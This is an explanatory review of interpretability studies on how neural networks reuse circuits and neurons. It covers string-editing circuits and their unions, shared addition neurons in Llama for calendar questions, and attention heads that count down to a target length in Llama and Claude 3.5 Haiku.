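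The size and faithfulness of a circuit depend on the penalty λ. The circuit for copying kept 30% of the nodes with a faithfulness of 0.999 at a λ of 10⁻⁶, 13% with 0.943 at 10⁻⁴, and 2% with 0.228 at 10⁻². Mondorf and colleagues used 10⁻⁴ for the single-string operations and 10⁻⁵ for the rest. They suggest that harder operations need more of the network, because the circuits for joining two strings keep 34% and 39% of the nodes, while those for single strings keep 13% to 20%. But the circuit for repeat grew from 20% to 32% of the nodes when they lowered λ from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵, so the lighter penalty may explain much of the difference.

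To check the method, the researchers wrote programs for copy, echo, reverse and swap and turned them into small transformers with Tracr, the compiler described earlier. The search recovered exactly the right nodes in all four. The compiled echo program was right only 42% of the time, and its circuit faithfully reproduced this behaviour.

### Running a circuit on another task

The faithfulness score here is 1 minus a normalised Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is related to KL divergence and ranges from 0 to 1. Identical output probabilities score 1. The six single-string circuits scored above 0.94 on their own tasks, and the other four scored 0.90 to 0.99.

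A circuit's scores on other tasks need more careful interpretation. The copy circuit scored 0.64 on the swap task even though it does not swap symbols. Swapping changes only the first and last symbols of a string, so a circuit that copies the string still gets everything in between right. Only the positions where the correct outputs for copying and swapping differ can show whether the circuit swaps anything, and there it scored 0.01.

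Even so, the copy circuit gave the right answer to 16% of the swap prompts. The test prompts include repeated uses of an operation, and swapping twice restores the original string, so copying is sometimes correct. This may also explain its 10% score on reverse, since reversing twice has the same effect. It scored 0% on echo and repeat, which always lengthen the string.

The circuits for repeat, echo and swap could all copy, with accuracies of 90%, 83% and 65%. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that these operations may use copying, and describe the copy circuit as largely embedded in the others. The node counts only moderately support this description. The echo and swap circuits contain 56% and 54% of the copy circuit's nodes, and the repeat circuit, which copies best, contains only 42%.

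The overlap between two circuits is the number of nodes they share divided by the total number of distinct nodes in the two. Most pairs have an overlap of 0.20 to 0.30. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift, which all rearrange a string without changing its length, overlap with one another by 0.36 to 0.42. Two random sets of nodes the size of these circuits would overlap by about 0.09.

That baseline is probably too low. In the last three decoder layers, every single-string circuit keeps 21% to 45% of the cross-attention outputs and at most 4% of anything else, so circuits would overlap there even if their cross-attention nodes were chosen at random. These circuits are not interchangeable despite their high overlap. The reverse circuit was right on 1% of swap prompts, and the shift circuit was wrong on every reverse and swap prompt.

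The circuit found depends as much on the ablation method as on the task. Training a mask for the same operation with five random seeds gave the same circuit every time. But when the researchers replaced ablated activations with zeros instead of averages, the new copy circuit had an overlap of only 0.19 with the original. The original copy circuit had a larger overlap, 0.34, with the circuit for reverse.

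### Merging two circuits

In a union of two circuits, each node outside both circuits takes its average value from the first circuit's task, so the order of the circuits matters. The table gives the accuracy of all five unions that Mondorf and colleagues report. The starting figure in the last column is the accuracy of whichever circuit did better alone.

| Union | First circuit's task | Second circuit's task | Largest gain on another task |
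|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat + reverse | 86% → 69% | 96% → 10% | echo, 6% → 78% |
| Swap + reverse | 94% → 60% | 96% → 45% | shift, 7% → 33% |
| Swap + repeat | 94% → 84% | 86% → 0% | reverse, 27% → 56% |
| Shift + echo | 95% → 56% | 93% → 46% | copy, 83% → 94% |
| Reverse + echo | 96% → 80% | 93% → 6% | swap, 8% → 27% |

The most striking result is in the first row, where the repeat circuit gets 6% of echo prompts right and the reverse circuit gets none, but their union gets 78%. However, the union can hardly reverse a string any more. Every union does worse than each original circuit at that circuit's own task, whereas adding a second function to a program normally leaves the first one working.

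In all five cases, the first circuit kept a larger share of its accuracy than the second. The averages that replace missing nodes may be responsible. They come from prompts that all name the same operation, so they can carry information about which operation to perform, and the second circuit runs with averages from prompts that name a different one. Merging each pair in the opposite order would test this, but Mondorf and colleagues do not report those results.

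In *CircuitTree*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) saw similar damage when they merged circuits that recognise speech sounds by taking plain unions. They attribute this to the circuit with more active parts dominating, and to the union switching on parts that help one circuit but harm the other. A more selective method later let them build a syllable transcriber.

### Composition in the programmer's sense

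In programming, composing two functions means passing the output of one to the other. Composing repeat and reverse cannot produce echo, because reversing a string preserves its length and repeating it doubles the length, so no sequence of the two can turn four symbols into five. Composing swap and reverse cannot produce shift either. Shift turns A B C D into B C D A, but swap and reverse, applied in any order and any number of times, give only A B C D, D B C A, D C B A and A C B D.

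The unions must therefore gain these abilities in some other way. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that the second circuit's nodes move the activations towards a state suited to another task the model can already do. The full model is almost perfect at echo, so the union may contain enough of the nodes needed for it. The union of repeat and reverse keeps about 28% of the nodes, while the circuit found for echo needs only 15%. The study did not test whether the repeat circuit can also perform echo when the same number of random nodes is added, which would be a useful control.

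Prompts that nest different operations would be a more direct test, but Mondorf and colleagues tested their circuits only on prompts that use a single operation, sometimes more than once. The model gets 88% of the dataset's official test prompts right, so it can often carry out one operation on the result of another. Researchers could ablate the reverse circuit while the model processes "echo reverse A B C" and check whether it then echoes the unreversed string.

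In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) came closer to how a programmer combines subroutines, by passing the output of one subnetwork to another. They trained a small network with three hidden layers to compute a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) for binary numbers, with a penalty that pushed unneeded weights towards zero. For each calculation, they then extracted the weights that most affected its output. To compute a(a + b), they ran the addition subnetwork on a and b, rounded its output to binary digits, and passed the result to the multiplication subnetwork together with a. With a strong enough penalty, this matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy on the same calculation without retraining.

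The two subnetworks work as separate functions here, but the researchers connected them by deciding which to run first and converting its output into a valid input for the second. The experiment does not show that the full network computes a(a + b) by adding and then multiplying. The accuracy measure is also lenient, because it counts correct binary digits instead of entirely correct answers.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, include the controls that the string-editing study lacks. They trained transformers to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Simple tasks, such as proving "p and q" from p and q, use one rule, while compound tasks, such as proving "(p and q) or r", use several.

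In the version with ordinary dense weights, keeping only the union of the relevant simple circuits preserved 93% of the model's predictions on compound tasks. A union of circuits for the wrong simple tasks preserved 77%, and random sets of nodes with the same size and distribution across layers preserved 30%. Choosing the right circuits helped, but most of the advantage over random nodes probably came from parts that any of these proofs would need. If unions of the wrong string-editing circuits did similarly well, 78% on echo would be much less impressive.

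Sheng and Fu also found that circuits for compound tasks contain nodes that are in none of the relevant simple circuits. In a model with three-quarters of its weights fixed at zero, removing these extra nodes lowered accuracy on the five compound tasks from 97.5–100% to 29.5–94%. Accuracy on the simple tasks stayed at 99.5% or higher. Some of the extra nodes may connect the simple operations, as the calling code does in a program, and a union of the simple circuits would leave them out.

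### Earlier studies with masks

Researchers had already been using learned masks to look for modules for several years, with results that seem to conflict. Csordás and colleagues masked individual weights. Each weight starts with a 0.9 probability of staying on, and training adjusts these probabilities while repeatedly drawing random masks of 0s and 1s.

They wanted to know whether networks use separate modules for different operations, and whether they reuse the same module when an operation recurs. To test separation, they trained networks to either add or multiply two numbers, depending on an extra input. The two operations used largely different weights in the hidden layers but shared more weights in the first and last layers. Reuse was much rarer, and in the double-addition experiment described at the start, the networks learned addition twice.

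In another experiment, a network learned a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels scrambled in a different way. Only the first layer needed to change, since it could unscramble the pixels and pass them to the existing later layers. Instead, the network used new weights for each task and began to share weights between tasks only when few unused ones were left.

Csordás and colleagues also used SCAN, a dataset in which a network must translate commands such as "jump twice" into "JUMP JUMP". They first trained networks on all kinds of commands, so that the weights could handle every combination. They then learned a mask using only some of the commands, for example a set in which "jump" appeared only by itself. The remaining subnetwork did badly on the combinations missing from mask training. The mask had removed nearly half of the output weights for "JUMP".

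The researchers concluded that the networks had separate weights for particular combinations instead of general rules. But the result could also come from mask training, which rewards small subnetworks. If a shortcut that needs few weights is enough for the commands in the mask's training set, the search may discard a general rule that the full network uses.

Lepori and colleagues looked for subnetworks that handle the parts of a single compound task. In one version, a network is given four images and has to pick the one that breaks a rule. In the other three, one shape is inside another and touching it. The network might check "inside" and "touching" separately, or it might learn a template for the two together. The researchers used continuous sparsification to find a subnetwork for "inside", then tested it on sets where the odd image broke only the "inside" condition and on sets where it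 broke only the "touching" condition. They ran the same tests on the network with that subnetwork removed.

If the network checks the conditions separately, the "inside" subnetwork should do better on the first kind of set, and the rest of the network should do better on the second. Many networks showed this pattern. So did BERT-Small, a four-layer language model, when it had to check whether the subjects and verbs of sentences were singular. The separation was clearer in language models pretrained on ordinary text, but similar pretraining did not help with images.

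The evidence was mixed. One type of image network had a compact subnetwork for detecting whether shapes touched, but seemed to spread the counting of shapes over many weights. Three sets of results did not differ statistically from those for networks with random weights. This comparison matters because searching so many weights can find a subnetwork that performs a task even in a network that never learned it.

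The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Lepori and colleagues found separate parts for different operations, and so did Csordás and colleagues when they compared addition with multiplication. The negative results concern whether a network reuses a part in another place. Lepori and colleagues add that the SCAN experiments never looked for a subnetwork for one operation, such as a general "repeat". Each of their own networks learned only one compound rule, so their experiments could not show whether a second rule would use the same "inside" detector.

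Csordás and colleagues suspect that networks duplicate operations because routing is hard to learn. To reuse an addition module, a network must give it numbers from different places in the same format and send each result to the right place. They found that sharing depended more on whether two tasks had the same inputs and outputs than on whether they needed the same operation. In the string-editing model, all ten operations read from one encoder and write through one decoder, so its circuits may overlap more than they would in a model that needs the same operation in different places.

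## A shared addition mechanism in Llama for numbers, months, weekdays and hours

Csordás and colleagues found that small networks may learn addition twice when two tasks receive their numbers through different inputs. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, doesn't seem to have this duplication. Feucht and colleagues found that it uses the same small group of neurons to add numbers and to answer questions about months, weekdays and hours, although the prompts share little wording.

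### Turning a dial or adding numbers

A model could answer "What month is six months after August?" by rotation. If the twelve months lie 30 degrees apart on a circle, with August at 240 degrees, adding six months means rotating another 180 degrees. This gives 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, where February is. Alternatively, the model could treat August as the number 8, add 6 to get 14, and subtract 12 to get 2, which is February.

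Llama's mistakes do not fit the idea that it adds by rotating around a circle. A circle has no first month, so four months after November should be as easy to compute as four months after January. But accuracy falls each time the sum passes the end of a cycle, which is 12 for months, 7 for weekdays and 24 for hours. Rotation was a reasonable guess because researchers already knew that language models arrange their vectors for months and weekdays in circles, and that small transformers trained only on sums that wrap around can learn to compute by rotation.

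| Task | Sum within the first cycle | Second cycle | Third cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 68% | 31% |
| Weekdays | 95% | 88% | 25% |
| Hours | 100% | 81% | 18% |

Questions with larger sums also tend to involve longer intervals, which may make them harder for other reasons. But even when the interval was at most 12 months, Llama missed about a third of the questions whose answers lay beyond December.

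Llama may not use the weekday circle as a continuous scale. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved Llama's activations in equal steps around the circle in an early layer. The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days, as if the model had seven separate states. Mentioning a time of day moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, although neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. These results do not rule out rotation by whole days, but they show that a model need not use a smooth curve through seven points as a continuous scale.

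### The answer appears in layer 18

To find where Llama combines the month with the interval, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which learns which part of an activation carries a chosen variable. They applied it at the last token of the prompt, separately for the starting month, the interval and the answer. If they had found the part that carries the starting month, for example, copying it from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer "December", which is two months after October.

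The interval reaches the last token by layer 15, and attention in layer 18 appears to bring in the month. Just before the MLP block in layer 18, swapping the month gave the predicted answer in 93% of test cases, and swapping the interval did so in 98%. Just after the block, the success rate for the month was about 80 percentage points lower and swapping the answer now worked 85% of the time, apparently because the block had used the month and the interval to compute a result.

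Weekdays, hours and plain addition prompts such as "6+8=" gave the same pattern. The researchers trained the search separately on each task, so the results could have differed in layer. Addition differed only in that swapping either number before the block worked just 62% to 64% of the time, perhaps because Llama had already mixed the two numbers.

The researchers also looked for the circle of months or weekdays at the last token, but they could not reliably find it for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the answer could be patched. Llama therefore does not seem to need that circle to combine the inputs.

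### Patching between sums and calendar questions

If the result in layer 18 is an ordinary sum, the model should be able to use it in a different task. Feucht and colleagues ran the model on "6+8=" and copied the part of the activation that carries the answer into a question about months. The model should then convert 14 to February, regardless of the question's original answer.

For months, the patched model gave the predicted answer about as often as the unmodified model answers such questions correctly. The success rate was at least 40% for weekdays and hours too. The patch did not make the model answer a question about months with "14", so later layers were converting the number rather than just repeating it.

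Patching in the opposite direction gives stronger evidence against rotation. When the researchers copied the result of "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the model tended to output 14. Month prompts with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but their patched results produced different numbers. A rotation on a 12-month circle would have lost this difference, because both sums end at the same point.

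The patch produced the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers with an extra hundreds digit, such as 114 instead of 14, as correct. The extra digit probably appears because questions about months never need a hundreds digit, so the patched activation does not specify one.

The same experiment helps explain the model's mistakes. Llama gets "twenty months after October" wrong, yet patching from that question into an addition prompt can produce 30, the correct sum. For month questions that the model answered wrongly, the correct sum appeared in 63% of interventions. This is close to the rate for all month questions, which suggests that many errors happen when the model converts the sum to a month, not when it adds. Anyone trying to fix these errors would therefore do better to look after layer 18. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the later layers perform the conversion.

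The results for weekdays are less clear because weekdays have no standard numbering. In the patching experiments, Llama behaved as if Monday were 5. In another experiment, described below, the best results came from treating Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. The researchers say they do not understand how the model numbers the days.

### Numbers as positions on several circles

Llama represents a number by its positions on several circles at once. On a circle with period T, the number n is at an angle of

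360° × n ÷ T

so numbers that differ by a multiple of T share a position. Each circle therefore records a remainder. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account from the interpretability company where several of the researchers work, uses 17 as an example. Its remainder is 1 on the circle with period 2, 2 on the circle with period 5, 7 on the circle with period 10, and 17 on the circle with period 100.

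Others had found similar structures in numerical tasks. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found a separate circle for each decimal digit in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, compared addition to turning the dial of a clock. Feucht and colleagues trained simple linear readouts on prompts like "6+8=" and found clear circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. With the same readouts, they found base-10 circles in layer 18 for the questions about months, weekdays and hours. In a sense, Llama rotates on the circles it uses for ordinary numbers rather than on one with twelve positions.

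The question "It is currently 18:00. What time will it be in four hours?" requires the sum 18 + 4 = 22. The table shows the calculation separately for each period, with the angle of the result in the last column.

| Period | 18 leaves | 4 leaves | 22 leaves | Angle of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0° |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 144° |
| 10 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 72° |
| 20 | 18 | 4 | 2 | 36° |
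| 50 | 18 | 4 | 22 | 158.4° |
| 100 | 18 | 4 | 22 | 79.2° |

On the circle with period 5, for example, 18 is at 3 × 72 = 216 degrees and 4 is at 288. Their sum is 504 degrees, and subtracting a full turn leaves 144, the position of 22. The addition on each circle requires no carried digit from another, which may be why Mueller and colleagues had little success finding the carry in Llama-3.1 8B.

A single circle with period 100 could identify every number from 0 to 99. But neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error could turn 22 into 21 or 23. On the circle with period 2, odd and even numbers are 180 degrees apart. The circles with short periods narrow the choice to certain numbers, and those with long periods indicate which of these is right. All six periods divide 100, however, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. This fits the extra hundreds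 in the patching experiment.

Finding such periods in a model does not prove that the model calculates with them. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found signals with periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, in older word vectors and even in how often each number occurs in ordinary text. They also trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, on the same text. The LSTM had the stronger signal at period 10, yet a linear classifier that recovered a number's last digit well from the transformer's vectors could not do so from the LSTM's. It failed there because numbers with the same last digit can have vectors that are very different in other respects, so the groups overlap even if their averages form a clear pattern.

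Feucht and colleagues therefore tested whether changing Llama's positions on the circles would change its answers. For "four months after March", the sum is 7, so the answer is "July". Changing the position on every circle to the one for 6 should make Llama answer "June" instead. Across all four tasks, such changes usually moved the answer as predicted. The directions used to make these changes came from addition prompts alone, so their effect on months is good evidence that the tasks share a representation.

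But the researchers had to make the circles ten times their normal size. The intervention worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". The positions in layer 18 influence the answer, but the rest of the model can apparently override them when the circles are their normal size. Goodfire acknowledges that this makes its account incomplete.

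### How the neurons add

The MLP block in layer 18 moves the circles to their new positions. Llama's MLP neurons differ slightly from the kind described at the start, because each has two sets of input weights. If h is the residual stream after rescaling, and g and u are the two sets of weights, the neuron's activation is

s(g · h) × (u · h)

where s is a nonlinear function. The neuron then adds its activation multiplied by a fixed vector d to the stream.

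This multiplication lets a neuron combine the starting time with the interval. In about 17 of the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues identified, one factor depends mainly on the starting time and the other mainly on the interval. In one such neuron, the first factor is active for hours that are multiples of five, such as 15:00. The second is active for intervals that leave 1 when divided by five, such as six or eleven hours. A standard identity shows why products are useful for adding angles:

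cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

This formula gives the position of x + y using only values that depend on x alone or y alone. The neurons do not implement it exactly, and each contributes only part of the result.

The neurons fall into groups, one for each period. Neurons in the period-5 group activate in a pattern that repeats every five numbers, and their vectors d point along the plane of the period-5 circle. Each neuron can be drawn as an arrow in that plane. Its activation sets the arrow's length, and a negative activation reverses the arrow's direction. Adding the arrows end to end gives the position of the answer.

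In an idealised version with only two neurons, one neuron's arrow would point to 0 degrees and the other's to 90. For 18 + 4, activations of −0.81 and 0.59 would give a combined arrow at 144 degrees, the position of remainder 2. Llama's period-5 group has six neurons. Their combined arrow points roughly in the right direction for different starting hours, although no single neuron gives the answer.

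The group for period 2 has two neurons. One responds when an even and an odd number make an odd sum, and the other when two even numbers make an even sum. They push in opposite directions. Setting both to zero made Llama give more probability to neighbouring answers of the opposite parity. One would expect this kind of error if the smallest circle separates neighbours that are close together on the larger ones.

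### Selecting and removing the 28 neurons

Feucht and colleagues chose neurons by where they write. For each task, distributed alignment search had already found the subspace that carries the answer just after the MLP block. If the columns of R span that subspace, the score of a neuron with output vector d is

ω = ‖Rᵀd‖ ÷ ‖d‖

The score is 1 if the vector lies entirely in the subspace and 0 if it is at right angles to it. The researchers chose a threshold of 0.4 by eye from the scores for addition.

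For addition, 28 neurons passed the threshold, about 0.2% of the block, compared with 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. All of the neurons in these three smaller sets, except one hours neuron, were also in the addition set. The addition neurons missing from the months and weekdays sets all have larger periods, which makes sense because these questions involve smaller sums. The two neurons with period 100 passed the threshold only for addition.

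A neuron that writes to the right place may still have little effect, so the researchers also ran ablations. The table gives accuracy for intervals of at most one cycle and for sums of two numbers up to 100.

| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 left in the block | 28 set to zero | 28 with signs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 3% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 15% |
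| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 20% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 16% |

Keeping only the 28 neurons meant removing others from one MLP block. The attention heads and every other layer kept working, so the 28 did not answer the questions by themselves. But they account for most of what their block contributes. Removing thousands of other neurons from the block lowered addition accuracy by 8 percentage points, while removing these 28 lowered it by about 70. When only the 28 remained, the errors were mainly on sums of large numbers, so the threshold may have excluded some neurons with large periods.

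Setting the neurons to zero did not reduce accuracy to chance (about 0.5% for addition and 8% for months), so other parts of the model must also contribute to the answer. Reversing the neurons' signs lowered accuracy more, probably because it points the arrows at a wrong answer instead of removing them.

The results mostly held for other wordings. When the question was "Today is Monday. In three days, what day will it be?", with different days and intervals, setting the neurons to zero reduced accuracy from 95% to 50%. Even intact, Llama was much worse at some other versions. It got only 19% right when asked in which month a pregnant woman would give birth. On a question about the time of a flight, accuracy fell from 39% to 23% without the 28 neurons and to 20% when they were the only ones left in the block, so the rest of the block matters at least as much for that wording.

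The 28 neurons seem to perform one operation for several tasks, as a subroutine would. But the ablations covered only addition and questions that depend on it, so they do not show whether the neurons also matter for other tasks, such as grammar or factual recall.

### Other questions, formats and models

Feucht and colleagues tested only one model, and only on questions that count forwards. They did not ask which month is four months before July, or how long it is from July to September. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) came closer to asking about intervals in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*. Their prompts equate the time from January to March with the time from May to another month, so the model has to infer the two-month interval to answer "July".

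The researchers separated the part of the activation that depends on the first two months together from the part that depends on all three. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the first part hurt performance most around layers 15 to 17. Removing the second sharply lowered accuracy after layer 17, just as activations began to group by the answer. Six other models, including versions of Qwen, Gemma and Mistral, went through the same two stages. This suggests that the order of steps is common, but not that these models use the same neurons or compute an ordinary sum such as 14 as an intermediate step.

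Llama models also seem to reuse neurons when the same calculation is written in a different format. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested three Llama-3 models on the same calculations written as symbols, Python code and word problems. For each format, it ranked the MLP neurons in later layers by their effect on the answer, then kept those that ranked highly in all three. Llama-3-8B could add and subtract almost as well as before when only a few hundred of these neurons per layer were left active in the later MLP blocks. It did much worse with random sets of the same size.

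Naganna and colleagues also looked at calculations that the model got right in one format and wrong in another. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one fixed over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. But the successful run had already solved the same problem, so the copied activations may simply have carried the answer. The shared neurons also did not always behave the same way across formats. Only 54% of those for addition fitted the same set of numerical patterns in all three formats, and the average across the four operations was 31%.

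Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found reuse in less obvious places in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in 2024. It approximated the model's MLP neurons with 30 million learned features that are easier to interpret. For 36 + 59, one group of features estimated the sum as near 92, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together these gave 95.

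Haiku divides addition in a similar way to Llama, where circles with large periods give a number's approximate size and the circle with period 10 gives its last digit. But the Haiku feature responds to one pair of final digits, like an entry in a memorised table, whereas Llama's neurons respond to many pairs and jointly compute the answer.

The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text that never mentions addition. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where the model had to predict the end of an interval that began at minute 6 and would last about 39 minutes. Another example was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, published in 1995. Since 1995 is 1959 plus 36, predicting the year requires adding a number ending in 9 to one ending in 6. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to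 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the last digit.

Haiku can also use a sum as an intermediate step. For "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9, but they also activate features that use 9 in the multiplication. Other features respond to the form of the expression and favour the multiplication, so the model answers 27. This is quite close to how a program calls a function and passes on its result. But the evidence comes from a few selected examples, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also did not find out how the model recognises that a journal reference or a table requires addition.

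## Attention heads that count down to a target length

Lindsey and colleagues found Haiku's addition features active in texts that don't obviously involve arithmetic. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen deliberately searched for such unexpected uses in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*. They traced part of a circuit that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct uses for one narrow task, then looked through ordinary text for other places where it is active.

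### Where the model reads the target length

A typical prompt is "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'." For targets of up to ten words, nearly all the model's sentences were exactly the right length. For a target of 24 words, the median error was still under four words.

The model reads "10" and "-word" as separate tokens. To find out where it stores the length, the researchers took prompts that asked for different lengths and patched the residual stream from one prompt into another at each of these tokens, one layer at a time. For example, suppose the model answers a request for six words with "The astronomer cleaned her old telescope" and a request for ten with "The astronomer cleaned her old mirror before using the telescope". The researchers would run the ten-word prompt with its answer cut off after "old" and patch in activations from the six-word prompt. If this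 raises the logit of "telescope", the patch has made the model more likely to end the sentence at six words.

Patches at "-word" began working at about layer 4, which suggests that attention copies the length from "10" to this token in the first few layers. They stopped working after layer 18 of the model's 80, so attention in layer 18 seems to be the last step that reads the length from "-word". The vector there may still contain the length after that, but later layers no longer use it.

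### Three heads with staggered activity

To find the heads responsible, Dunefsky and colleagues measured the size of the vector that each head in layer 18 moved from "-word" to each later token. Only three heads had outputs noticeably above zero. L18H28 (layer 18, head 28) is most active fairly early in the sentence, L18H24 becomes active in the middle, and L18H30 peaks right at the end.

The heads' total output grows smoothly and is largest just before the sentence should end, for both short and long targets. Later layers could estimate how much of the sentence is left from the size of this total and from which head contributes most. One head that peaks in the middle would not be enough, because its output passes through the same values as it rises and as it falls.

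The researchers selected the heads by the size of their output, and the paper reports no experiment that disables them. Since no other head in layer 18 takes much from "-word", at least one of the three probably matters, but the model may not need all of them. The researchers also lined up sentences of different lengths by the fraction completed, so the pattern could mean "80% finished" rather than "two words left".

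### How a head compares two numbers

To detect the end of a sentence, a head has to compare the target length with the current position. The key at "-word" carries the length and the query at the current token carries the position, so the head attends more to "-word" when the two match.

This depends on the model storing numbers along a curve, where the match between target and position can peak and then fall. If the model stored them as distances along a line, multiplying a target of 10 by positions 8, 10 and 12 would give 80, 100 and 120, so the result would keep rising after the sentence should have ended. In a simplified version of the curve, each word is 15 degrees further round a circle, so a target of 10 is at 150 degrees. The cosine similarity between target and position is then 0 at position 4, 0.87 at position 8, 1 at position 10 and 0.87 again at position 12. Another head could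 turn every position forward by a further 45 degrees, and its best match would come three words earlier, at position 7.

Llama's real curves are more complicated than a circle, but Dunefsky and colleagues found the same kind of match. They used random strings of 5 to 49 characters, both here and in the experiments below. For L18H24 and L18H30, keys and queries were most similar when the position was about equal to the target length. L18H28 matched early positions with longer targets, which fits its earlier activity. All three heads share keys, so the differences in when they respond come from their queries.

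### Lengths that the prompt does not state

The model can also infer a target length. If a prompt contains two random strings of 20 characters, each between backticks, the model predicts that a third string will end after about 20 characters too.

The researchers guessed that the model stores the length at the closing backtick. To test this, they gave it two strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters and replaced the activations at both closing backticks with those from a prompt whose strings had 10 to 24 characters. Then they ran the model through a third long string and recorded where a closing backtick first became the most likely next token. The predicted end moved to roughly the shorter length, and was almost as accurate as when the model had been given the shorter strings.

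This is good evidence that the closing backticks hold the length. However, the patch replaced everything at those tokens, and any later head could have read it, so the experiment does not show that the three countdown heads were responsible.

A second, more direct experiment compared these heads' keys in requests for a sentence of a given length, strings between backticks, and DNA sequences. For each length in one kind of prompt, the researchers found the length in another kind with the most similar key. The pairs fell close to a straight line, with an r² of 0.93 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit. The slope of the line is a conversion rate between units. For example, if the key for 5 words were most similar to the key for 20 characters, the key for 10 words should be most similar to the key for 40 characters.

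The keys for stated and inferred lengths are therefore very similar, apart from the change of unit. Feucht and colleagues had stronger evidence for their addition neurons because copying a sum from one task into another changed the answer. The equivalent test here would be to copy the key for a stated length into a prompt with random strings and check where the model ends the next string, but the paper does not report one.

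### Searching unlabelled text for other uses

The DNA prompts came from a search of ordinary text. To build a detector for, say, "two words left", Dunefsky and colleagues took the mean attention output of layer 18 at that point in many sentences like the "telescope" one and subtracted the mean output at all other points. The dot product of the resulting direction with the layer's attention output at any token is a score that should be high if the model is about to reach the end of something.

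They calculated these scores for 10,000 samples from the Pile, a large collection of training text, and for 5,000 conversations between people and chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 summarised and labelled the high-scoring passages, and the researchers picked out interesting ones.

| Text with high scores | What determines the length |
|---|---|
| Tweets within news articles | the usual limit of 280 characters |
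| DNA sequences | earlier sequences of the same length |
| SHA-256 hashes (codes that identify files) | always 64 characters |
| Cells in tables drawn with plain characters | the width of cells in the row above |
| A series of coin tosses | a number given earlier in the chatbot's reply |
| A number rounded to about 15 digits | the user's request |
| Haikus | the 5-7-5 pattern of syllables |

Nothing in the articles marks where a tweet begins, so the model has to detect that the text is a tweet before it can estimate where the tweet will end.

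The range of examples suggests that the heads are useful well beyond the original task, but a high score shows only a correlation. The detector reads the output of the whole attention layer, so heads other than the three could have produced the score. The researchers also picked the examples by hand and did not report how many high-scoring passages had nothing to do with length. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that people can often find a plausible meaning in the top examples for an arbitrarily chosen direction. The apparent meaning can also depend on the texts searched. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a neuron whose top examples seemed to concern song titles in one dataset but not in another.

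McDougall and colleagues tested the copy-suppression head in GPT-2 small more strictly. They ablated the head across a collection of web text and sampled from the 5% of predictions where it had helped most. In 80% of the sample, the head met the three conditions they had specified for copy suppression. A similar test in Llama could show how much of the countdown heads' effect comes from tracking length. It would also show whether disabling the heads damages unrelated predictions, which matters in deciding whether to call them part of a subroutine.

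### Line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The countdown heads resemble a mechanism that Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku (*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, 2025). The model's task was to predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width, as in some emails and court rulings, which meant inferring the width from earlier lines. In one prompt, a line can hold 50 characters and the current one already has 42. The next word, "aluminum", doesn't fit because it needs ten characters with its space and full stop. The model gives a line break a probability of 79%.

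The mechanism has four parts:

1. Attention heads in the first two layers estimate the number of characters in the current line. Each starts from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and adjusts for unusually long or short tokens.
2. The line-break tokens hold the width of the earlier lines, which the model appears to count in a similar way.
3. "Boundary heads" compare the two numbers. Their weights rotate one curve relative to the other, so that the best match comes shortly before the line is full. They usually come in sets of about three, which peak at different distances from the end. One of them has similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left, and the others help distinguish these cases.
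4. Later layers compare the space remaining with the length of the word that the model is about to predict.

Gurnee and colleagues tested these quantities more thoroughly than the Llama study tested its heads. When they ablated the few dimensions that represent the number of characters remaining, the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. Substituting the value for a different number of remaining characters changed whether the model broke the line. These results are evidence that the dimensions are specific to line breaking, at least in ordinary prose.

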